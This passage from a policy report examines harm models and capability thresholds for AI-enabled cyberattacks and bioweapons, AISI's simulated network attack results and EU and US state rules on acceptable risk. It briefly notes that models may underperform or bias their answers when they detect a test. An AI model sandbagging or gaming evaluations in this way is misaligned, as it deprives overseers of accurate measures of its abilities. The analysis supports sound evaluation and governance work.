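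Baseline data on attacks without AI will also become scarce as criminals use AI for more of their work, often without anyone noticing. Jackson and colleagues conclude that studies with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure uplift. Righetti's proposed laboratory trial would partly avoid the problem by giving its comparison group AI models from 2023 instead of no AI.

Most models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Righetti's six parameters form 15 pairs that could be linked, and the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware model form 45. A Bayesian network can represent these links as a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, but a variable that depends on five yes-or-no variables needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian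 networks also can't include feedback, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other.

Simulating experts with AI would make all these numbers cheaper to estimate, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable AI system might also give biased answers if it recognised why it was being questioned.

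Jackson and colleagues recommend that several teams model the same risk with different structures, as climate scientists do. The teams might disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which defence would reduce it most, which would be enough for some decisions. Workshop participants also wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter and to revise their models whenever a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears, not only on fixed dates. The participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

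## Can a harm model set one threshold for every company?

Two companies can release equally capable AI models and treat them differently, because each company sets its own capability thresholds and often uses private tests to check whether a model has reached them. Anterola and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on the stricter company to relax its rules. Their paper is the fullest attempt so far to use expected harm to define a common floor, a minimum threshold that applies to every developer and is measured the same way. Companies could still set stricter rules. The paper arrives at a floor for cyberattacks but not for biology, and the cyber floor depends little on the harm estimate.

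### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

The calculation starts from GovAI's estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this sum among ten kinds of attack, which they sort into five tiers of attacker. For each kind, they choose a number of attempts, a success rate and a cost per success that multiply to give its share of the total. For account theft through phishing, for example, they use 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a cost of $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion.

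They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. For phishing, they assume that AI brings 20% more attempts and that 12% of the new attempts succeed. The added harm is 16 million new attempts × 12% × $10,000 per success, or $19.2 billion a year.

| Attackers | Main crimes | Baseline a year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
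|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled, high volume | Phishing, simple malware | $120 billion | 15% to 20% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| Fraudsters and ransomware affiliates | Payment fraud, ransomware against smaller firms | $140 billion | 10% to 15% | 20% to 30% | $23.25 billion |
| Professional groups | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18 billion |
| Elite groups | Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.24 billion |
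| State level | Infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | 2% | 0.1% to 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

The first two tiers, common crime, account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the added harm. The last two add almost nothing because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mostly draws unskilled newcomers into these attacks and that nearly all of them fail. Halstead and Righetti estimate that AI could add $1 billion to $10 billion a year through worms alone, but they assume an open-weight model capable of elite exploits.

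The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed six of ten simulated attacks on a company network. The simulated network had no defenders, and the AI started with access to it, so a real attack on a large company would presumably succeed less often. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, mostly taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

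### Solving for access

In the toy example at the start of this report, a regulator chose an acceptable amount of harm and worked back to a test score. That step fails here. If *p* is the share of simulated attacks that the AI completes, the table's figures imply

added harm per year ≈ $49.9 billion + $30 billion × *p*

Anterola and colleagues set the limit on harm at $1 billion a year. Even for an AI that never completes the simulation, the modeled harm is fifty times the limit, so no test score would bring a public service under it.

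They therefore work back to access instead, using their multiplier for the release condition. They call it exposure, and it is 100% for a public service. To stay under $1 billion, exposure can be at most

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

A limit of $500 million would allow about 0.7%. The next table gives their estimates for each release condition.

| Release condition | Exposure, from low-skilled to state-level attackers | Added harm a year | If the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
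|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% for all | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public service | 100% for all | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 60% falling to 45% | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1% rising to 9% | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | About 0% | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

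Exposure rises with skill among vetted customers because a low-skilled criminal would rarely pass an identity check, while a state could pose as a legitimate business. It falls with skill for the filtered service, though Anterola and colleagues give no evidence for that pattern or any other exposure figure. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, jailbreaks work, and criminals steal accounts or model weights. Much of this information may not be public.

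The $1 billion threshold comes from state laws such as California's SB 53, where it refers to the damage from one incident. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each, so a model could exceed the threshold without causing a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference. Because it is only 0.2% of the baseline, many ordinary tools that criminals find slightly useful might also exceed it.

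### Which conclusions hold up

Anterola and colleagues chose every input themselves except the $500 billion, and they used single values instead of ranges. The table below includes some of their tests and two others that use their figures.

| Assumption | Added harm from a public service | Exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
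| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |
| AI never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| Defensive AI cancels all the added common crime | $18.25 billion | 5.5% |
| Existing attackers in the first three tiers also reach the higher success rates | $164 billion | 0.6% |

The last row matters because the original calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to new attempts, even though criminals already at work would presumably use the same tools.

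The estimated harm from a public service stays far above the $1 billion limit in every row. Changing only the number of attempts would bring it under the limit only if AI raised attempts by at most 0.3% for each kind of attack, instead of by up to 20%. The conclusion about public access is therefore robust if the benefits to defenders are left out.

The defensive test in the table covers only cancelling the crime that AI adds, but defensive AI could also reduce existing crime. A 14% cut to the $500 billion baseline would offset the whole $67.9 billion.

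The conclusion about vetted access is much less certain. Professional groups contribute about half of the $0.32 billion total, which would exceed $1 billion if their exposure were 5% instead of 0.9%.

The division of the baseline among the ten kinds of attack is even weaker. It implies about one successful attack a year on the scale of NotPetya, possibly the most expensive cyberattack ever, and six more that cost $3 billion each. Ransomware accounts for up to $155 billion of the baseline, but Chainalysis counted only $813 million in ransoms in 2024. If ransoms make up a fifth of the damage, as in SaferAI's small-company scenario, total ransomware damage that year was about $4 billion.

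Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted the rows to add up to $500 billion and that the large share of common crime is a modelling choice. Without the two ransomware rows, the added harm would still be about $48 billion, so the errors matter mainly for judging which crimes AI worsens most.

### The proposed floor

The proposed cyber floor uses the simulated attack itself. AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, is a chain of 32 steps that ends with control of a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so evaluators can also measure partial progress.

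A model would cross the floor if it completed the whole chain at a rate above zero, using a budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) and a software setup that is the same for every company. Its developer would then have to add safeguards.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10, with 10 million tokens |
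| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | about 11 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | not published | 6 of 10 |

The sources give different results for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues take 2 of 10 from OpenAI's report, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* give the same figure from AISI's first results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published later in May, gives 3 of 10. It also reports the 6 of 10 for the later version of Mythos Preview. That version was the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in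 3 of 10 attempts.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If the two models were equally capable, a difference at least as large as 2 against 6 would arise about 17% of the time, and one at least as large as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a wider dispute over whether Mythos is ahead, since GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both models cross the floor whether or not Mythos is ahead.

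Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no test to a minimum success rate because any rate, such as 5%, could be disputed. No model had completed the chain before 2026, so they regard the first completion as a clear change in ability. They say the floor would stand even if their dollar estimates changed. The harm model gives a reason to care about this ability and who has access to it, but it does not determine the threshold.

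The fixed token budget makes results comparable, but criminals can use more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails at 100 million might succeed with more.

Anterola and colleagues suggest two levels above this floor: finding unknown software flaws without human help, and breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. AI systems have already reached the first level for open-source software, where one project reported 203 confirmed new flaws. The simulated attack can't test the second level. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, undefended simulations will soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response.

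### Why one lucky run is enough

Anterola and colleagues state the rule in terms of a confidence interval so that a single noisy result would not decide the matter. Evaluators would calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the model's completion rate, and the model would cross the floor if the lower end exceeded zero. But the lower end exceeds zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so a single result can still decide the matter.

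With a 95% interval, the lower end is the completion rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one completion in *n* runs, it is the value of *p* that solves

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025

With ten runs, *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.25%. For any number of runs and any confidence level below 100%, the lower end is zero only when the model never succeeds, so the rule is the same as "at least one completion".

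If the test worked properly, one completion proves that the model's success rate is above zero. Whether a weak ability shows up at all depends on luck and on how many times the evaluators test for it.

| True completion rate | Chance of at least one completion in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | almost 100% |

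If a model completes the chain 10% of the time, a developer that runs only five tests would avoid the floor more often than not. Anterola and colleagues require evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance, so that a developer can't choose it after seeing the results, but they do not propose a number.

The older models' zero completions are also weaker evidence than they look. Anterola and colleagues list 0 completions in 15 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, but AISI gave it the full budget in only five. Zero completions in five runs is consistent with a true completion rate as high as 52%, and zero in ten with a rate of up to 31%. The older models completed half of the steps or fewer on average, which is better evidence that they were not close to finishing.

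A rule that guarded against luck would require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed some positive rate. If that rate were 5%, three completions in ten runs would be enough (the lower end is 6.7%) but two would not (2.5%). GPT-5.5 would then cross the floor according to AISI's later figure but not its first. More runs would reduce the problem. Ten completions in 50 runs, the same rate as two in ten, would put the lower end at 10%.

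### Why there is no biological number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but don't assign values to its factors. Researchers can use observed data to correct a wrong estimate for cybercrime, but there have been too few sophisticated biological attacks to do this for biological weapons.

A limit in dollars would also be very strict. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, $1 billion corresponds to about 114 deaths a year, less than 6% of his baseline of 2,000 deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. A laboratory trial the size of Active Site's could not detect so small an increase.

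There is also no biological equivalent of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covers the whole attack chain, that current models have not mastered and that outside groups have confirmed, but found none. Leading models now score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test and experts about 22%, but the test covers only part of the chain. Models already get the maximum score on a set of long written questions about biological threats.

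Anthropic's trials with expert participants come closest to covering the chain. They compare the quality of laboratory plans written with and without AI. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Models may also perform below their ability when they detect a test.

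A single threshold is also hard to set because AI's effect on the overall chance of a successful attack depends on which stages it improves. Anterola and colleagues describe six stages that must all succeed, and AI helps most with those that depend on information. If two of those information stages already succeed 80% of the time, an AI that made both certain would raise the overall chance by a factor of only about 1.6. Raising one difficult hands-on stage from 10% to 30% would triple the overall chance.

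For two of the six stages, though, an attacker may have several routes and need only one to work. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance of completing the stage is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A model that included only one route would understate that chance by a factor of 2.7, and the chance of completing two such stages by a factor of about 7.

Alternative routes also reduce the relative effect of AI. If AI raises the chance of success on one of the three routes from 10% to 30% and the other two stay at 10%, the chance of completing the stage rises from 27% to 43%, a factor of 1.6 instead of 3. So a model with a single route would understate the baseline risk and overstate the uplift. The truth probably lies between a single route and three independent ones, since an attacker who lacks the skill for one route may also lack it for the others. Anterola and colleagues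 leave the question open and suspect that the answer depends on the attacker.

They also warn that any reassurance from the hard stages is temporary, because AI-controlled laboratory equipment may turn some physical obstacles into information problems.

They describe how a future floor could work instead of giving a number. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift exceeded a preset limit, such as a doubling of the chance of success, and if the uplift came mainly from the difficult stages.

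This rule is very sensitive to uncertainty. The Active Site trial's estimate of 1.42 for a typical task had a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that uncertainty is lognormal, the 90th percentile is about 2.1, so the result would exceed a limit of 2 on that task even though the trial found no statistically significant effect. A larger trial with the same central estimate would fall below the limit. Developers would have a reason to pay for better evidence, but a poorly measured model could exceed the limit before a more dangerous, better measured one.

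### A threshold made of probabilities

Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticise yes-or-no limits of the kind that Anterola and colleagues later chose. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (University of California, Berkeley, January 2026), they object that a strict cut-off treats a model just below it as safe and hides how uncertain the measurement is. They recommend Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked variables described in the previous section.

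A modeller breaks a general threshold into measurable variables. Each variable has several possible states, such as a low, medium or high volume of attacks. The modeller estimates the probability of each state from benchmarks, incident data and expert opinion, giving more weight to more confident experts. When new evidence arrives about one variable, a program updates the probabilities for all the others.

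Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with phishing. Their network connects variables such as an AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. The evidence they collect that could inform it includes a 2024 study in which 54% of recipients clicked links in messages that an AI had researched and written. The rate was the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

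The paper's network has no published probabilities and gives no result, so a small invented one has to show what the method adds. Suppose that AI writes 30% of phishing messages, that filters let through 20% of those and 10% of the rest, and that the click rates are 54% and 12%. The chance that a message gets through and the recipient clicks is

0.3 × 0.20 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.12 ≈ 4.1%

Multiplying the average rate of getting through the filters (13%) by the average click rate (24.6%) would give 3.2%. The network gives the higher figure because the messages that get past filters more often are also more convincing. An ordinary attack chain with one average probability per step leaves out this connection.

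A network can also be used to estimate causes from outcomes. In the example, AI wrote 30% of the messages sent but about 79% of those that led to a click. A threshold based on a network can also change with circumstances. If a regulator wanted the combined chance to stay below 5%, the chance would reach that limit when AI wrote 40% of messages, or about 90% if filters stopped AI-written messages as well as they stop others. By contrast, the floor based on The Last Ones stays the same however good defences become.

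This method needs a lot of data and maintenance. Jackson and colleagues warn that incident data on AI-enabled attacks is often missing, that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports, and that a network soon becomes obsolete unless someone updates both its structure and its numbers. They argue that the method has worked for rare accidents, such as ship collisions and accidents at chemical plants, but criminals' use of AI changes faster than a chemical plant does.

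They suggest checking a network against known cases, for instance by entering only the evidence available before a major AI-assisted attack and seeing whether it predicts the attack. Because there are few such cases, a network could pass the check by luck.

A single network shared by all developers could give comparable risk estimates, but only if they agreed on its structure and sources. The companies would still need a limit on acceptable risk. Jackson and colleagues' sample threshold refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which is as vague as the company wording they criticise. They think society must decide when risk becomes intolerable, since this can't be determined statistically, and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks usually have little influence over the companies that create the risk.

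## What must developers state about acceptable risk under the EU Code and US state laws?

The EU's Code of Practice and the laws of California and New York let developers decide how much risk from an AI model is acceptable. Developers must explain their limits, mainly to a regulator in Europe and to the public in the US. The idea that each company sets its own limits goes back to a promise 16 companies made in May 2024.

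### The Seoul commitments

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an online summit that the UK and South Korea co-hosted. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

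In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, "would be deemed intolerable" (text from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

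Each company decides for itself which risks it finds intolerable, and no authority can fine a company that breaks its promise. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to go further and develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The EU's Code of Practice, published just over a year later, has no shared threshold.

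A later pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", doesn't appear to set a limit on risk either. Ten AI companies and six governments backed it in November 2026. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* mentions no limit on risk among the terms, and notes that Google and Meta had not signed.

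### What signing the Code means

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the Code's drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered at any time, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

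Article 55 of the Act obliges these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code describes how they can do so. The Code's final version dates from 10 July 2025, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs. The part on systemic risk, the Safety and Security chapter, sets out ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

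Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the chapter to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

The Code as a whole had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The commitments in the Safety and Security chapter apply to only some of them, because many have no model with systemic risk. xAI signed that chapter but not the other two, on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

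### From scenarios to an estimate

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must complete steps that resemble those of a quantitative risk model.

| Measure | What the signatory commits to do | Closest part of a quantitative model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Identify the model's systemic risks | Choice of risk |
| 2.2 | Develop scenarios for each risk | Attacker, target and aim |
| 3.1 | Gather information such as incident data, forecasts and expert opinion | Baseline and expert elicitation |
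| 3.2 | Test the model, for example with benchmarks or trials with human users | Key risk indicators |
| 3.3 | Model the pathways to harm | Attack chain |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Expected harm |
| 4.1 | Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Comparison with a limit |

Signatories must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The definition of cyber offence concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". This clearly covers worms and attacks on power grids, but it may not cover simple phishing and payment fraud, which make up much of the harm that Anterola and colleagues expect. A company could argue that such crime is large in total but not sophisticated. A regulator could answer that the definition also mentions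 lower barriers for attackers and the scaling of attacks.

Measure 3.4 allows the estimate to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. It gives three examples of acceptable formats, which are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of ratings such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros.

Rating likelihood and impact in words can hide large changes in risk. In Righetti's model, two AI coaches raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. Most people would call both figures "unlikely", and the impact is "high" in both cases, so the ratings would stay the same after a sevenfold increase in risk. A range of percentages could show the change.

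Another part of the same measure could push companies towards quantitative estimates. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" estimation methods, and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If quantitative models came to be seen as the forefront, a company that gave only qualitative estimates might have to explain why. That argument is weak for now, because the measure expressly permits qualitative estimates and SaferAI warns against basing decisions on its own numbers.

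### What a risk tier must contain

Commitment 4 covers the decision itself. A signatory has to write down its risk acceptance criteria and explain how it will use them. For the four named risks, the criteria must include "systemic risk tiers", and Measure 4.1 sets three conditions for these:

- The company must define them by what a model can do. It may add the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures.
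- They must be measurable.
- At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

A tier is therefore a capability threshold to which a company may add a risk threshold. A developer that used only a limit on expected deaths or losses would not meet the measure for biological or cyber risks. For other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended a similar reliance on capability thresholds in 2024. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code.

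For each tier, the company must describe the safeguards it would need once a model reached that tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions.

The third condition ensures that there is always a higher tier, but a company can satisfy it by adding a new one whenever a model reaches the top. The measure does not require the highest tier to mark a level of ability at which development stops.

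The company must then justify why its criteria ensure that each risk, and the "overall systemic risk", are acceptable. The glossary doesn't define "acceptable". The overall risk is also hard to assess without numbers, because a company can add expected deaths from different scenarios but can't add a biological tier to a cyber tier. The duty to consider the total is probably the strongest reason in the Code for a developer to estimate expected harm, although a written argument could also satisfy it.

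### The safety margin

Signatories must leave a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and must account for the uncertainty that the model may become more capable after the tests, that the tests may have understated its ability, and that attackers may bypass the safeguards. The chapter does not specify the size of the margin or a method for calculating it.

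The simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues use as a cyber threshold shows how a company might calculate a margin. Suppose a company defines a tier as a model that completes the attack 10% of the time. Five runs without a completion would be too few to show that a model is below the tier. To bring the upper end of the 95% interval below 10%, the company would need 36 runs without a completion. This would account only for chance variation between runs, so the company would still have to allow for better prompting, larger token budgets and later improvements to the model.

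A company could also set its tier well below the level it considers dangerous. That margin would allow for all three uncertainties at once, though someone would still have to judge how large it should be. The Model Report, which a signatory writes for each model and sends to the EU's AI Office, must describe the margin, so the AI Office will be able to compare margins across companies even though it has not prescribed one.

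### If the risk is not acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The rule covers a company's internal use as well as public release. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to take three steps:

1. Hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.
2. Add safeguards or stronger security.
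3. Assess the risks again and make a new determination.

The company can therefore go ahead later if the second assessment comes out better. It can also change the release condition, for instance by offering the model only to vetted customers. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (August 2025) found no agreement among its expert participants on what measures to take when a model breaches a threshold. They widely agreed that the amount of computation used in training should not by itself determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

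In the Model Report, the company must justify its decision in detail and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also compare the model's risk with all safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. A risk modeller would run the formula once with safeguards and once without. The comparison shows the effect of the safeguards, but the measure doesn't require the baseline without AI that is needed to calculate uplift.

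A determination can also become outdated, and the company may have to update its report after a serious incident, a near miss, a large change in the model's abilities or an improvement in testing methods. It generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

A signatory may use a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning that it scores no higher on simple benchmarks and nothing else suggests a greater risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. In effect, the Code treats the risk level of mid-2025 models as acceptable unless there is evidence against it. This is the closest the Code comes to a common reference point for acceptable risk, and it is based on comparing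 models rather than on an amount of harm.

### Should the developer choose the level?

The main argument for leaving the choice to developers is that a number in the Code would have rested on very uncertain estimates. In Righetti's report, the AI coaches add about 12,000 deaths a year under the higher estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, and about 2,000 when the lower estimate is applied to everyone except PhDs. A legal limit of 5,000 added deaths would have blocked the model under the higher estimate and allowed it under the lower. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the chapter's opening recitals that finding the most effective methods for safety is still "an evolving challenge", and a fixed number might have discouraged companies from developing better methods.

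The argument against letting developers decide which risks are acceptable is that they earn the revenue from accepting a risk, while other people would suffer most of the harm. Two signatories with equally capable models could set different risk tiers, reach opposite decisions and both comply, so the Code does not remove the pressure on the stricter company to relax its rules. Koessler and colleagues would prefer governments to set the underlying limits.

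The Code contains some checks on this conflict of interest. Under Commitment 8, for instance, the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or products. A company must describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, but it need not involve them. The AI Office sees the company's safety framework and Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require, but it usually receives the report only when the model goes on sale. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a release.

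Signatories have to publish a summary of their framework and their reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

Uncertain estimates are a good reason not to impose a binding limit, but they don't justify letting each company choose its own format. The AI Office could ask every signatory to state the probability and severity it considers acceptable in percentages and euros, the third of the Code's formats, and leave the level to the company. Outsiders could then see whether one company accepts ten times as much risk as another. Companies might still pick optimistic assumptions, but others could check their figures.

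### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The draft contained no key performance indicators (specific measures for checking whether a company has kept a commitment). Its chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version, and sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

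The final text follows the same approach to acceptable risk. A signatory has to write a detailed justification instead of meeting a figure set by someone else. This gives companies more freedom and the AI Office more work, because the Office has to judge each argument on its merits.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models applied before regulators could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

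The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is between two and seven people per company if the Code's chairs were right to expect 5 to 15 companies, and the companies test their own models with much larger teams. A new scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

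The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. The first set covered safety and security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

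A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined, and the AI Office can start its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient. Risk acceptance criteria are not among the subjects that Mondaq lists. The public therefore doesn't yet know whether the AI Office would challenge a company's choice of tiers, or what it would consider an inadequate justification.

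### What the AI Office has clarified

The AI Office has said the most about acceptable risk in its discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses. These clauses in a company's framework let it accept a risk because another developer's released model already creates that risk. The AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed them on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office holds that companies may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

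The clauses matter because the harm a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that cybercriminals do $20 million of damage a year without AI, and $45 million once one developer has released a capable model without safeguards. A second developer then releases an equally capable model. The second model also enables $25 million of added harm a year compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with the current market, because criminals already have the first model.

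The second developer can fairly argue that withholding its model would prevent little harm. But once both models are available, withdrawing the first would also prevent little harm, so each developer could point to the other's model to justify keeping its own available. A rule based only on marginal risk would therefore let total risk rise to whatever level the least careful developer allowed.

The Code itself contains one provision of this kind. Signatories need not apply its security commitment, which protects models from theft, to a model less capable than one that anyone can download. The reasoning is stronger here because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

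At an earlier meeting, the AI Office and signatories also discussed how to predict when AI systems will reach higher levels of risk, including by combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast would conceal individual companies' plans, but regulators could still see that a higher risk tier is close.

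Other official work on related questions includes a proposal from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, to use safety benchmarks alongside measures of ability when deciding which models pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for risk. It compares the text with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no comparable official study of Commitment 4, and so no official interpretation of "acceptable".

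### California and New York

The US state laws are more specific about the size of the harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two figures.

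SB 53 also counts an incident only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The third condition leaves out much of what the cyber risk models measure.

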